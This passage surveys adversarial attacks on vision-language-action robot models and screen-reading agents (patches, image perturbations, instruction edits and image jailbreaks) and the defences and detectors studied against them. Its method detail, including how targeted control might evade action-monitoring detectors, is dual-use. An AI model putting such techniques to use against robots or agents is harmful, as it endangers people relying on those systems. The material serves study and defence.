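A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs robot movements. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) divides it into three parts. A vision encoder turns each small area of the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A large language model combines these embeddings with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands for the arm and gripper. Developers usually start from parts already trained on images and text, then adapt them to robot control. *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) notes that many current models combine the same two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2.

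OpenVLA, an open model that several of these attacks target, outputs seven numbers at each step. Three move the robot's hand, three rotate it, and one opens or closes the gripper. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that the model picks each movement from 256 levels, much as a classifier picks a label. Neighbouring levels differ by only about 0.007, so a perturbation can change the model's choice while barely changing the movement. Other models, such as π₀, generate continuous movements, often a sequence of them at a time.

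Six movements with 256 levels each and two gripper positions give about 560 trillion possible actions per step, far too many for CopyCAT, which needs a separate mask for each action. An attacker can instead prepare perturbations for one whole task or for a few useful movements, as TAKO does for four directions.

### Patches meant for several robot models

Lu, Yu and colleagues (UPA-RFAS, November 2025) and Fu, Jiang and colleagues (VLA-Hijack, May 2026) have designed universal patches meant to transfer between vision-language-action models (VLAs). Han, Yao and colleagues explain in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) that the attacker builds such a patch using surrogate models or representations that several models share.

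VLA-Hijack is untargeted. Its title refers to "visual proprioception", which presumably means the model's estimate of where its own arm is, based on the camera image. A patch that disrupts this estimate could make the robot miss its object without moving it in a direction the attacker chose. Wang, Han and colleagues had already noticed that some of their patches looked much like the joints of a robot arm. They suspected that the models had been trained on too few kinds of robots and camera angles, and had come to rely on the arm's appearance.

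Han and colleagues tested UPA-RFAS on π₀-FAST, a version of π₀ that outputs its actions as discrete tokens. The robot failed 14.5% of its tasks with no patch, 20.8% with an ordinary-looking picture as the patch, and 26.0% with the UPA-RFAS patch. Just over half of the increase came from having any picture in view, and the adversarial pattern added only about five percentage points. This may understate what UPA-RFAS can do, because Han and colleagues used it as a comparison for their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully. They list it among attacks that use a fixed target action, but they report a failure rate, which doesn't show whether the robot took that action.

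A patch can also work on several models because the attacker built it on all of them. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a textured sphere with a radius of 3 cm that disrupts a two-armed robot when placed in its workspace. They had no gradients, so they estimated them from the robot's behaviour. The texture has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 numbers, and estimating a single gradient by finite differences would take 98,304 trials. Yang and colleagues instead changed all the numbers at once in random directions, ran the robot, then ran it again with all the changes reversed. The difference between the two runs shows whether that random combination helped. This method needs only two trials per estimate, but the estimate is much rougher. Preparing the texture still took about a week on one graphics card.

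The sphere lowered average task success by 31.2% to 39.9% on two models, π₀ and RDT. Both models were used to prepare the attack, so these figures don't show transfer to an unseen model. The attack is also untargeted by design. Its texture is optimized to pull the arm off its normal path, make the task fail, and make the arm change direction abruptly.

### Forcing a chosen movement

One of the three attacks that Wang, Han and colleagues tested in 2024 was targeted. They used the weights of one OpenVLA model to optimise a patch that would make the model give a chosen value to one or more of the seven numbers it outputs. They tried the patch on four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned on a different set of simulated tasks. On average, these versions failed 23.5% of the time without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. A patch aimed at the three numbers that move the hand raised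 the failure rate to 100% when they optimised it on one of the four versions, and to 86.6% when they optimised it on an OpenVLA model trained on recordings of real robots.

These transfer rates are high, but they measure only how often the robot failed. The chosen value was always zero, meaning no movement along the chosen axis, but a robot that moves erratically also fails. There is some evidence that the patches had the intended effect, since the arm's range of motion along that axis shrank and larger patches brought the predicted actions closer to the target. However, Wang, Han and colleagues did not report how often the transferred patches produced the chosen value. All the victim models were also closely related to the surrogate.

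An attacker can change the instruction instead of the image. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025), who added an optimised string of text to OpenVLA's instruction. The string made the robot take low-level actions the attacker had chosen over many steps, even as the camera image changed. Jones, Robey and colleagues found the string with the greedy coordinate gradient method, which uses a model's gradients to decide which pieces of text to swap, so the attacker needs a model's weights.

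DURA, Han and colleagues' attack, can target a chosen action without access to the victim model's weights. The attacker sends the model images that contain a candidate patch and reads the movements the model predicts. At each update, the attacker tries random variations of the patch and shifts it towards those that bring the prediction closer to the chosen action. An image-generating model keeps the patch looking like an ordinary picture. By default, this takes 100 updates of 2,048 queries each, or 204,800 queries for one patch.

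OpenVLA failed 86.0% of its tasks with these black-box patches and 39.5% with an ordinary picture, while π₀-FAST failed every task with the patches. Han and colleagues call this the attack success rate, although it again counts only failures. They separately measure the share of steps at which the robot takes the target action, and say that it was high. Their test on a real robot arm gives more direct evidence, because the arm stopped when the printed patch came into view, resumed its task when someone removed the patch, and stopped again when the patch returned.

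The attacker's target policy here was about as simple as possible. "Stay still" and "move forward" each require the same command in every situation, so the attacker never has to look at the scene or change the patch. Puthumanaillam and colleagues point out that a useful task requires different movements at different moments. To put a bowl on a plate, the robot has to reach for the bowl, grasp it, lift it, carry it, line it up and let go.

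### Redirecting the whole task

Puthumanaillam and colleagues derive a bound that shows which errors matter most in such a sequence. Let eₖ be the difference, at step k, between the victim's action and the action that would lead to the attacker's goal. After K steps, the distance between the actual outcome and the wanted one is at most

L · (αᴷ⁻¹e₀ + αᴷ⁻²e₁ + … + eₖ₋₁)

where the last term belongs to the final step, L measures how strongly an action affects the situation, and α is the factor by which an existing deviation can grow from one step to the next. With α = 1.1 and 50 steps, an error at the first step counts about 107 times as much as the same error at the last. With α = 0.9 it counts about 0.6% as much, because the robot has time to recover. The bound uses errors in the situations that the victim actually reaches under attack, as the better of the two bounds by Ross and colleagues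 does.

The attacker therefore searches for harmful instructions by running the robot on slightly altered versions of the user's instruction, recording where each one leads, and checking what the same model would do there if given the attacker's instruction instead. The attacker keeps the versions that bring the model's responses to the two instructions closer together for the next round. The altered instruction must still read like the original and may not mention the attacker's goal. In one example, misspelling "stove" made the robot put a bowl on a plate. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of nine kinds of VLA. The attacker must run many candidates on the victim beforehand and be able to change the user's instruction.

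Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, apply the same idea to images. Their method, TRACO, looks for one fixed perturbation δ such that

π(o + δ, user's instruction) ≈ π(o, attacker's instruction)

for every observation o along the way. The attacker does not need a separate target policy, because the victim already knows how to do the other task. Nor does the attacker have to read the scene during the attack and choose a mask for each moment, as CopyCAT does. The same δ stays on every image and acts rather like a change of instruction, while the victim works out the individual movements itself.

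Preparing δ takes repeated trial runs, and in the early ones the perturbed robot goes wrong soon after starting. TRACO finds the point where the robot's hand strays too far from the path of a successful run (the threshold was 4 cm in one set of tests) and adjusts δ mainly to fix the behaviour there. It also keeps training on the earlier part of the path, because a change that improves later movements could otherwise spoil the grasp that must precede them. On one model, a perturbation trained on a fixed set of recordings redirected the robot in 43.6% of runs. Collecting new situations from attacked runs raised this to 58.4%, and concentrating on the point of failure raised it to 89.2%.

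In one example, three perturbations trained on recordings matched the attacker's target actions on those recordings more closely than TRACO's perturbation did. But when the robot ran, all three failed and TRACO's succeeded. An attacker who chose a perturbation by its fit to the recordings would therefore have chosen one that failed.

Across five VLAs, perturbing the whole image by at most 8/255 made the robot complete the attacker's task in 85.2% of runs. When the objects were in arrangements the attacker had not used in preparation, the rate was 75.9%. Random noise almost never had this effect. Patches covering about 3.5% of the image succeeded in about half of the runs, though in only about a fifth on one model. In 8 of 15 trials with a printed patch, a real robot arm picked up a watch instead of the toy bee its user had asked for. An earlier method succeeded in 4 of 15 trials, but the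 difference could easily be due to chance.

Attacks have improved quickly since Li and colleagues compared the existing ones in November 2025. The success rates on these tasks are also much better evidence of control than a failure rate, because a robot asked to move a plate rarely turns on a stove by accident.

But TRACO requires the victim's weights, and its patches transferred poorly. Ye and colleagues prepared patches on InstructVLA, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, and tried them on a variant that skips the reasoning and also receives readings of the robot's own position. On the original model, the best patches succeeded in 72.8% of runs, and in 53.6% with new arrangements. On the variant, the highest success rates were 12.0% and 8.0%. The patches worked partly by changing the written reasoning, which the variant doesn't produce, so they might transfer better between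 other pairs of models. Still, these agents seem to show the same gap between untargeted and targeted transfer that Liu and colleagues found in image classifiers. Some transferred patches made OpenVLA's relatives fail nearly every time, but the patches from InstructVLA rarely made even a close relative do the attacker's task.

On InstructVLA, TRACO's success rate also depended on the user's wording, falling from 72.8% to 19.6% when Ye and colleagues rephrased the instruction without changing its meaning. Rephrasing had much less effect on the other five models, where the perturbations covered the whole image and the success rate was still 81.2%.

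### Agents that operate a screen

A screen-reading agent receives screenshots, often with the text of the page, and responds by clicking and typing. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) studied such agents on realistic copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum websites. The attacker is an ordinary seller who can change only their own listing. In the image attacks, the seller alters one product photo by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels, and the photo takes up less than 5% of the page.

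Wu, Shah and colleagues wrote 200 tasks. In each, the attacker tries to make the agent either take an action, such as adding the seller's item to the cart, or get a fact wrong, such as an item's colour or price. The agents started on the page that contained the altered content, so the results don't account for the chance that an agent never visits it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the attacker succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o.

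| What the seller changes | What the seller needs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text in the listing | Nothing about the model | 40% |
| Photo, when a separate model writes captions for the agent | The weights of the captioning model | 31% |
| Photo, when GPT-4o writes its own captions | Public image encoders | 19% |
| Photo, with no captions | Public image encoders | 10% |

The last two rows are transfer attacks with no access to the victim. They use CLIP, a family of public models trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. The attacker chooses a text z that the image should seem to match and a text z⁻ that it should not, then looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

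cos(E(x + δ), T(z)) − cos(E(x + δ), T(z⁻))

summed over four CLIP models. E and T are the image and text encoders, and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. The aim is to make a photo of one thing look like another to models that process images in a similar way. The attacker never has to calculate which click should follow.

The attack loses some of its effect at each stage. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them supported the attacker's goal, but the agent achieved that goal in only 19% of tasks. When the attacker had the captioning model's weights, 92% of the captions supported the goal, and the agent achieved it in 31% of tasks. The photo's size and the surrounding text also matter. In a simplified test, the CLIP attack worked 13% of the time with a small photo in a large screenshot that also contained text describing it correctly, and 55% of the time with a photo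 that filled half the screenshot's width and no such text.

These 2024 figures come from models that are now old. In 2025, Aichberger and colleagues also studied on-screen image patches that make a computer-operating agent take an action the attacker chooses.

Readable text in view was the most effective attack in the table, and it is far easier to prepare than a perturbation because it requires no gradients, surrogate or pixel budget. The same sentence can work on many of these models because they can all read. Its main disadvantage is that people can read it too. An altered photo is harder to notice, and a seller can more plausibly deny having tampered with it.

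### Do shared image encoders make transfer easier?

Two game-playing agents trained separately share no weights, so an attacker who wants a surrogate has to train one. But many vision-language models start from a few public encoders, which an attacker can download without access to the victim or its training environment. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the attacker then needs a perturbation built on a public encoder such as CLIP that also changes the output of the victim's encoder, even if the victim's encoder has a different design or was trained on different data.

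Untargeted attacks do seem to transfer better between models that share a vision encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with different vision encoders but the same language model. Perturbations transferred well between CLIP-family encoders and between two encoders from another family, but poorly from one family to the other. Having the same language model made little difference.

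The advantage shrinks if a developer changes the encoder during later training. In *VEAttack* (2025), perturbations built on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL rarely worked on other models. The paper suggests that these encoders had adapted so much that their embeddings no longer resembled those of other models. VLAs go through further training on robot data, so an attacker who downloads the original encoder may not have an accurate copy of the victim's.

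Transferring a chosen response is harder, even when the encoders match. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) built images that make a model comply with harmful requests. They tested more than 40 models, including some with the SigLIP and DINOv2 encoder pair that is common in robots. Each image worked on the model it was built on, whatever the request, but had little or no effect on the others, including those with the same encoder. Building one image on eight models at once did not improve transfer.

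The attack transferred to some extent, but only between nearly identical models. When two models started from the same weights and one was trained on extra data, the image raised the second model's score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. Another two models started from the same parts but were trained to connect the encoder to the language model differently, and the image had no effect on the second. This suggests the connection matters as well as the encoder. When the attacker had eight models very similar to the victim, the attack transferred almost completely to most victims.

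Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may give the attacker too much freedom. A string of 20 tokens has at most about 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, whereas a 512 × 512 colour image has around 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. With so many options, a search can easily overfit, even to eight models at once. They add that better methods might still succeed.

Later methods have succeeded at a different goal, making a model respond to an image as if it showed content the attacker chose. In the tests in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the attacker perturbs one image so that a commercial model will describe it as if it were another. Four older methods never succeeded in these tests under a strict standard of similarity. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*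 (October 2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The two papers may not use the same standard, so their figures are hard to compare, but in the second paper's tests, the new method beat the best earlier one by 21.5 percentage points.

A fixed perturbation can do this as well. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single pattern that pushes any image towards a chosen target on commercial models that the attacker has never accessed. It raised the success rate on new images by 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini 2.0 over the best previous universal method. The pattern resembles a per-action mask, except that it controls what the model sees in the image rather than which action it takes.

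Schaeffer and colleagues may have failed where these later methods succeeded because they tried to make models comply with harmful requests, rather than only change what the models see. Encoders learn to represent what an image shows, so a perturbation that makes a photo resemble a cat to one encoder has a fair chance of doing the same to another. Compliance with a harmful request depends on how the language model uses the embeddings, which differs from model to model. Changing what a screen-reading agent sees can be enough to misdirect it, because an agent that mistakes one product for another may click on the wrong one.

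Whether these attacks carry over to a robot depends on what the attacker wants. Han and colleagues point out that no fixed image represents a robot action such as "move left", because the right image depends on the instruction, the scene and the position of the arm. A shared encoder therefore does little to help an attacker force a particular movement on an unknown model. It might help more if the attacker wants the robot to pick up the wrong object and can make that object look like the one the user asked for.

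## Can the victim notice or withstand the attack?

Developers can prepare an agent to withstand faint perturbations, but most tests of such defences used attacks that only try to lower the agent's score. Whether the results also hold against an attacker who wants the agent to follow a chosen policy depends on how the defence works. If no permitted perturbation can change the agent's action, the attacker can't make it take a chosen action either. But a detector that looks for strange behaviour may miss an attack that makes the agent behave sensibly.

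### Training the agent to keep its choice

Attacking an agent during training can fail to teach it to withstand attacks. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked half of a DQN's training frames. The trained agent averaged only 10 points in Pong without an attack, and it still lost every point under attack.

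They had more success with an approach based on the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent's task as a set of states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states. The SA-MDP adds an attacker ν, who can show the agent any state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s) in place of the true state s. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and on s.

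In this model, the best policy may have to be partly random. Suppose there are three states, each with one right action that earns a point and one wrong action that earns nothing. The attacker can make any state look like any other. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always picks the right action earns 100 without an attack. Under attack it earns 0, because the attacker can always show it a state where the other action is right. An agent that flips a coin earns 50 on average, with or without the attack. Zhang and colleagues prove that in some tasks, no policy is best in every state.

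They also prove that the return an attacker can take away is at most

α · max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

where D measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the agent's action probabilities change when ŝ replaces s, and the maximum is over all states and all permitted replacements. With γ = 0.99, α is nearly 20,000 times the largest reward. A DQN that always takes its highest-valued action has D = 1 if a perturbation can change its action in even one state, and the bound is then useless. If no perturbation can change any action, D = 0 and the agent loses nothing.

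The training penalty therefore tries to keep the agent's preferred action a* on top. For each state s in a training batch, it is

max{ max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

where the inner maximum is over all ŝ in B(s) and all actions a other than a*. The penalty stops falling once a* leads every other action by at least c on every permitted version of the state.

Finding the inner maximum exactly is too slow, so one version of the method computes an upper limit on it. If a* still ranks first at this limit, no perturbation within the budget can change the action, whether it is universal, targeted or computed for that frame. With a budget of 1/255, this was true of every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. The RoadRunner agent kept its full score under attack, so many of its other decisions may also have been safe. But the attack was untargeted, so the score doesn't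 show whether a targeted attack could have steered those decisions.

The protection weakens quickly once perturbations exceed the size used in training. Tekgul and Marchal tested Pong agents trained this way at ε = 1/255 (about 0.004). The agents kept the full score of 21 at ε = 0.01 but fell to about −20 at ε = 0.02. The CopyCAT example used ε = 0.03, although most of that mask was much fainter than the limit. Training against larger perturbations may make an agent less skilled, because an agent that must ignore larger changes may also have to ignore real differences between situations. Even at 1/255, the Freeway agent with certified actions scored 30 without an attack, compared with 34 for an ordinary DQN.

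Yamabe and colleagues, who developed the Behavior Imitation Attack, also propose a defence against attacks that impose a whole behaviour. They prove that a victim's sensitivity to false states matters most early in an episode, because an early change affects everything that follows. Their training penalty discourages the victim from changing its actions in response to false states, and gives later steps less weight. If the weight shrinks by a factor of 0.99 per step, step 100 counts about 37% as much as the first step, and step 500 less than 1%. They report that this makes agents harder to steer while preserving their performance on the original task. It is less clear how to apply the idea to an agent that runs for months without a natural starting point.

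### Predicting or cleaning the frame

Another way to protect an agent is to repair its input without changing its policy. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The defence runs the policy on both the received frame and the predicted one. If the two sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alarm and the agent acts on the predicted frame.

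This comparison should also work against targeted attacks. An attacker who changes the action creates a difference between the two sets of probabilities, even if the new action is sensible. But the prediction has to be accurate, and a target policy may lead the victim to screens that were rare in the predictor's training data. Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on a million frames per game and made the agent act at random 30% of the time, which adds some variety.

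In five Atari games, the agents kept much of their performance when many frames were attacked. The attacks used a budget of only 0.003, computed a new perturbation for each frame, and were not adapted to the defence.

Tekgul and Marchal tested Visual Foresight against UAP-S, their universal attack with one pattern for each position in the frame stack. They call the defence effective, but their table shows a Pong score of 0.7 at ε = 0.01, compared with 21 without an attack. Since UAP-S lowers an undefended DQN's score to −21, the defence recovered only about half of the lost points. The larger perturbation budget may partly explain this. A universal pattern is also in all the earlier frames, so the predictor may have copied some of it into its prediction.

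Denoising cleans the received frame instead of replacing it. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) trained a diffusion model on clean game frames. Their agent adds a little noise of its own to each incoming frame, then uses the model to remove noise step by step and produce several possible clean frames. It chooses the action with the highest worst-case value across these frames.

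The table gives average Pong scores under PGD. SA-DQN is a DQN trained with the penalty of Zhang and colleagues.

| Agent | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −20.8 |
| Denoising | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Faster denoising | 20.8 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 18.3 |

Most of the protection came from the denoising. Against a stronger attack at 15/255, an ordinary DQN with denoised input scored 18.8, while choosing actions cautiously without denoising scored −21. Faint noise turns a Pong screen into an image the game could never show, and the diffusion model moves it back towards a possible screen. It should do the same to a faint per-action mask, whichever action the mask favours, but Sun and Zheng tested only untargeted attacks that computed a new perturbation for each frame. They added the faster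 version because the full method was slow at run time.

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, robust training and denoising both failed against an attack that changed what the picture showed, for example by removing a pedestrian.

### Covering a patch

A patch occupies only part of the image, so a robot can try to cover it. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for patches by examining a VLA's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the output. Adversarial patches tend to attract attention, but the robot's arm does too, so RECLAIM calculates where the arm should appear and discounts the attention there. It then tries nine edits, such as blurring or filling with grey, on up to five suspicious regions. It runs the model on each edited image and gives priority to edits that draw attention away from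 the region and make the model more certain of its action.

Without a defence, the universal UPA-RFAS patch made OpenVLA fail every task. With the RECLAIM defence, OpenVLA completed 54.6% of its tasks, compared with 68.8% when there was neither a patch nor a defence. RECLAIM helped less on a second model, NORA, where a different patch had reduced success to 37.1% and the defence raised it only to 40.1%. When there was no attack, RECLAIM lowered OpenVLA's success on the longest tasks from 50% to 30%, although the average on the other tasks rose slightly.

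RECLAIM increased the average time per step from 265 to 549 milliseconds. The delay comes in long pauses, because the defence does its full search only once every 20 steps and each search takes nearly six seconds. Zhu and colleagues did not test RECLAIM against the targeted attack of Wang, Han and colleagues, and they measured only whether the robot completed its own task.

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or what the attacker wants. They prepare a set of masks, here meaning blank squares that hide part of the image, so that at least one of them completely covers any patch up to a certain size, wherever it is. The method has three steps:

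1. Cover one part of the image and record the action that the model predicts.
2. Add each mask in the set as a second cover, one at a time, and check that the predicted action hardly changes.
3. If it passes every check, carry out the action from the first step. Otherwise, start again with a different first mask.

One of the second masks always hides the patch, so an action that passes every check is close to what the model would do if the patch were hidden. With 64 masks, the search could take up to 64 + 64² = 4,160 predictions for a single decision, though it drops a first mask as soon as one check fails.

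In simulation, a version of OpenVLA completed 94% of its tasks under patch attacks and passed every check in those runs. On a real robot running π₀.₅, a newer version of π₀, a patch reduced the number of successful trials from nine out of ten to four. CertVLA raised it to six, but only three of these passed every check. With so few trials, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

The guarantee covers targeted patches as well as universal ones, but not perturbations spread over the whole image, such as CopyCAT's, because blocking those out would also block out the scene. It ensures only that the action is close to one the model would take with part of its view blocked, and that action may still be wrong.

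### Watching for unusual actions

Tekgul and Marchal's detector, AD³, monitors the agent's actions, not the images. Before deployment, it counts how often one action follows another in normal play. During a game, it keeps the same counts and measures how much they differ from the normal counts. It raises an alarm if the difference stays above a threshold for long enough. In Pong, AD³ detected every attack they tested and raised no false alarms. Those attacks were untargeted, and targeted attacks were outside the scope of the study.

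Targeted control may be harder to detect in this way because the actions still follow the regular patterns of a policy. Suppose that in normal play, after moving up, an agent chooses "up" again 80% of the time, "stand" 15% and "down" 5%. If an attack scrambles its choices so that each is about equally likely, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from normal play, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is about 0.61. If the attacker instead imposes a competent policy that chooses "up" 75% of the time, "stand" 15% and "down" 10%, the divergence is only about 0.02. A threshold low enough to catch this could also trigger false alarms, since an agent's choices vary from game to game.

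Some target policies would be easier to detect than others. Making a car circle the same block would produce unusual counts, but making it drive normally to the wrong address might not. AD³ also needs enough actions to fill its table of counts, so it can't detect a single forced action at a critical moment.

### Is a fixed mask easier to recognise?

A fixed mask repeats, so a defender can train a detector on it. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, made one universal patch for each of two VLAs and showed it 3 or 10 times during each run. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the patch from the internal activity of one of the models, π₀.₅. It detected the patch 82% to 85% of the time, and 93% to 96% of its alarms were correct. However, the patch was untargeted, and Horiba and colleagues did not test unfamiliar attacks or perturbations that change with every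 frame.

A fixed pattern should also be easier to find than a changing one, because a defender can average many frames. Suppose the defender predicts each frame, subtracts the prediction from the frame received, and is left with random errors of about 0.05 per pixel. The example mask from the CopyCAT paper changes each pixel by about 0.009, too little to see in one frame. But averaging 900 frames, a minute of play, shrinks the random errors to about 0.0017, and a pattern present in every frame would stand out clearly. A perturbation that changes from frame to frame would mostly average out along with the errors.

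Per-action masks fall between these cases. The defender knows which action the agent took on each frame and, if the attack works, can infer from it which mask was applied. With six equally common actions, the defender could average 150 frames per action, which leaves errors of about 0.004, less than half the size of the mask. Real prediction errors are not independent, and they also depend on the action, because an agent moves up when the ball is high. The method might therefore work less well in practice, and none of the defences described here uses it.

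### What can the agent do after an alarm?

An agent can detect an attack and still not know what it would have seen without it. When Horiba and colleagues' classifier detects a patch, the defence weakens one pattern of internal activity associated with the patch. At best, this raised the agent's success rate from 26.0% to 32.4%. Giving the defence the exact times when the patch was present did no better in that test (29.2%), so the main limit was the response, not the detector. Weakening the pattern all the time lowered π₀.₅'s success rate without an attack from 54.4% to 35.2%.

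False alarms make drastic responses impractical. The classifier raised one on at least 0.39% of the steps without a patch. At 15 decisions a second, that would be about one every 17 seconds, too often for a car to brake each time. CertVLA has a similar problem, because Lu and colleagues set its tolerance so that up to half of unattacked runs could fail a check at some point. When a decision fails the check, the robot takes the least inconsistent action it has found, without a guarantee.

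Stopping can itself be dangerous. A car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind, and one stopped in a traffic lane may block an ambulance. For self-driving vehicles, a "minimal risk condition" is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it can't safely continue. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* explains that the right response depends on the fault and the surroundings. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull over to the hard shoulder and slow down gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front sensor might stop at once.

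An article from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a proposal to rank possible stopping places, from an active traffic lane to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets out how to classify and choose between stopping manoeuvres, but its detailed requirements cover only the two simplest, stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane.

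Reaching a better place requires working perception, which an attack on the camera may have disabled. The vehicle could rely on any sensors the attacker hasn't reached. It could also act on predicted frames, as Visual Foresight does, but only briefly if it can no longer trust new images. Lin and colleagues trained that predictor to look at most five steps ahead, or a third of a second at the speed of their games. RECLAIM is slower, and a car at 50 km/h would travel about 80 metres during one of its full searches.

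A robot that always stops when it detects a patch would also do what some attackers want. In Han and colleagues' test on a real robot arm, for example, the target policy was to stay still.
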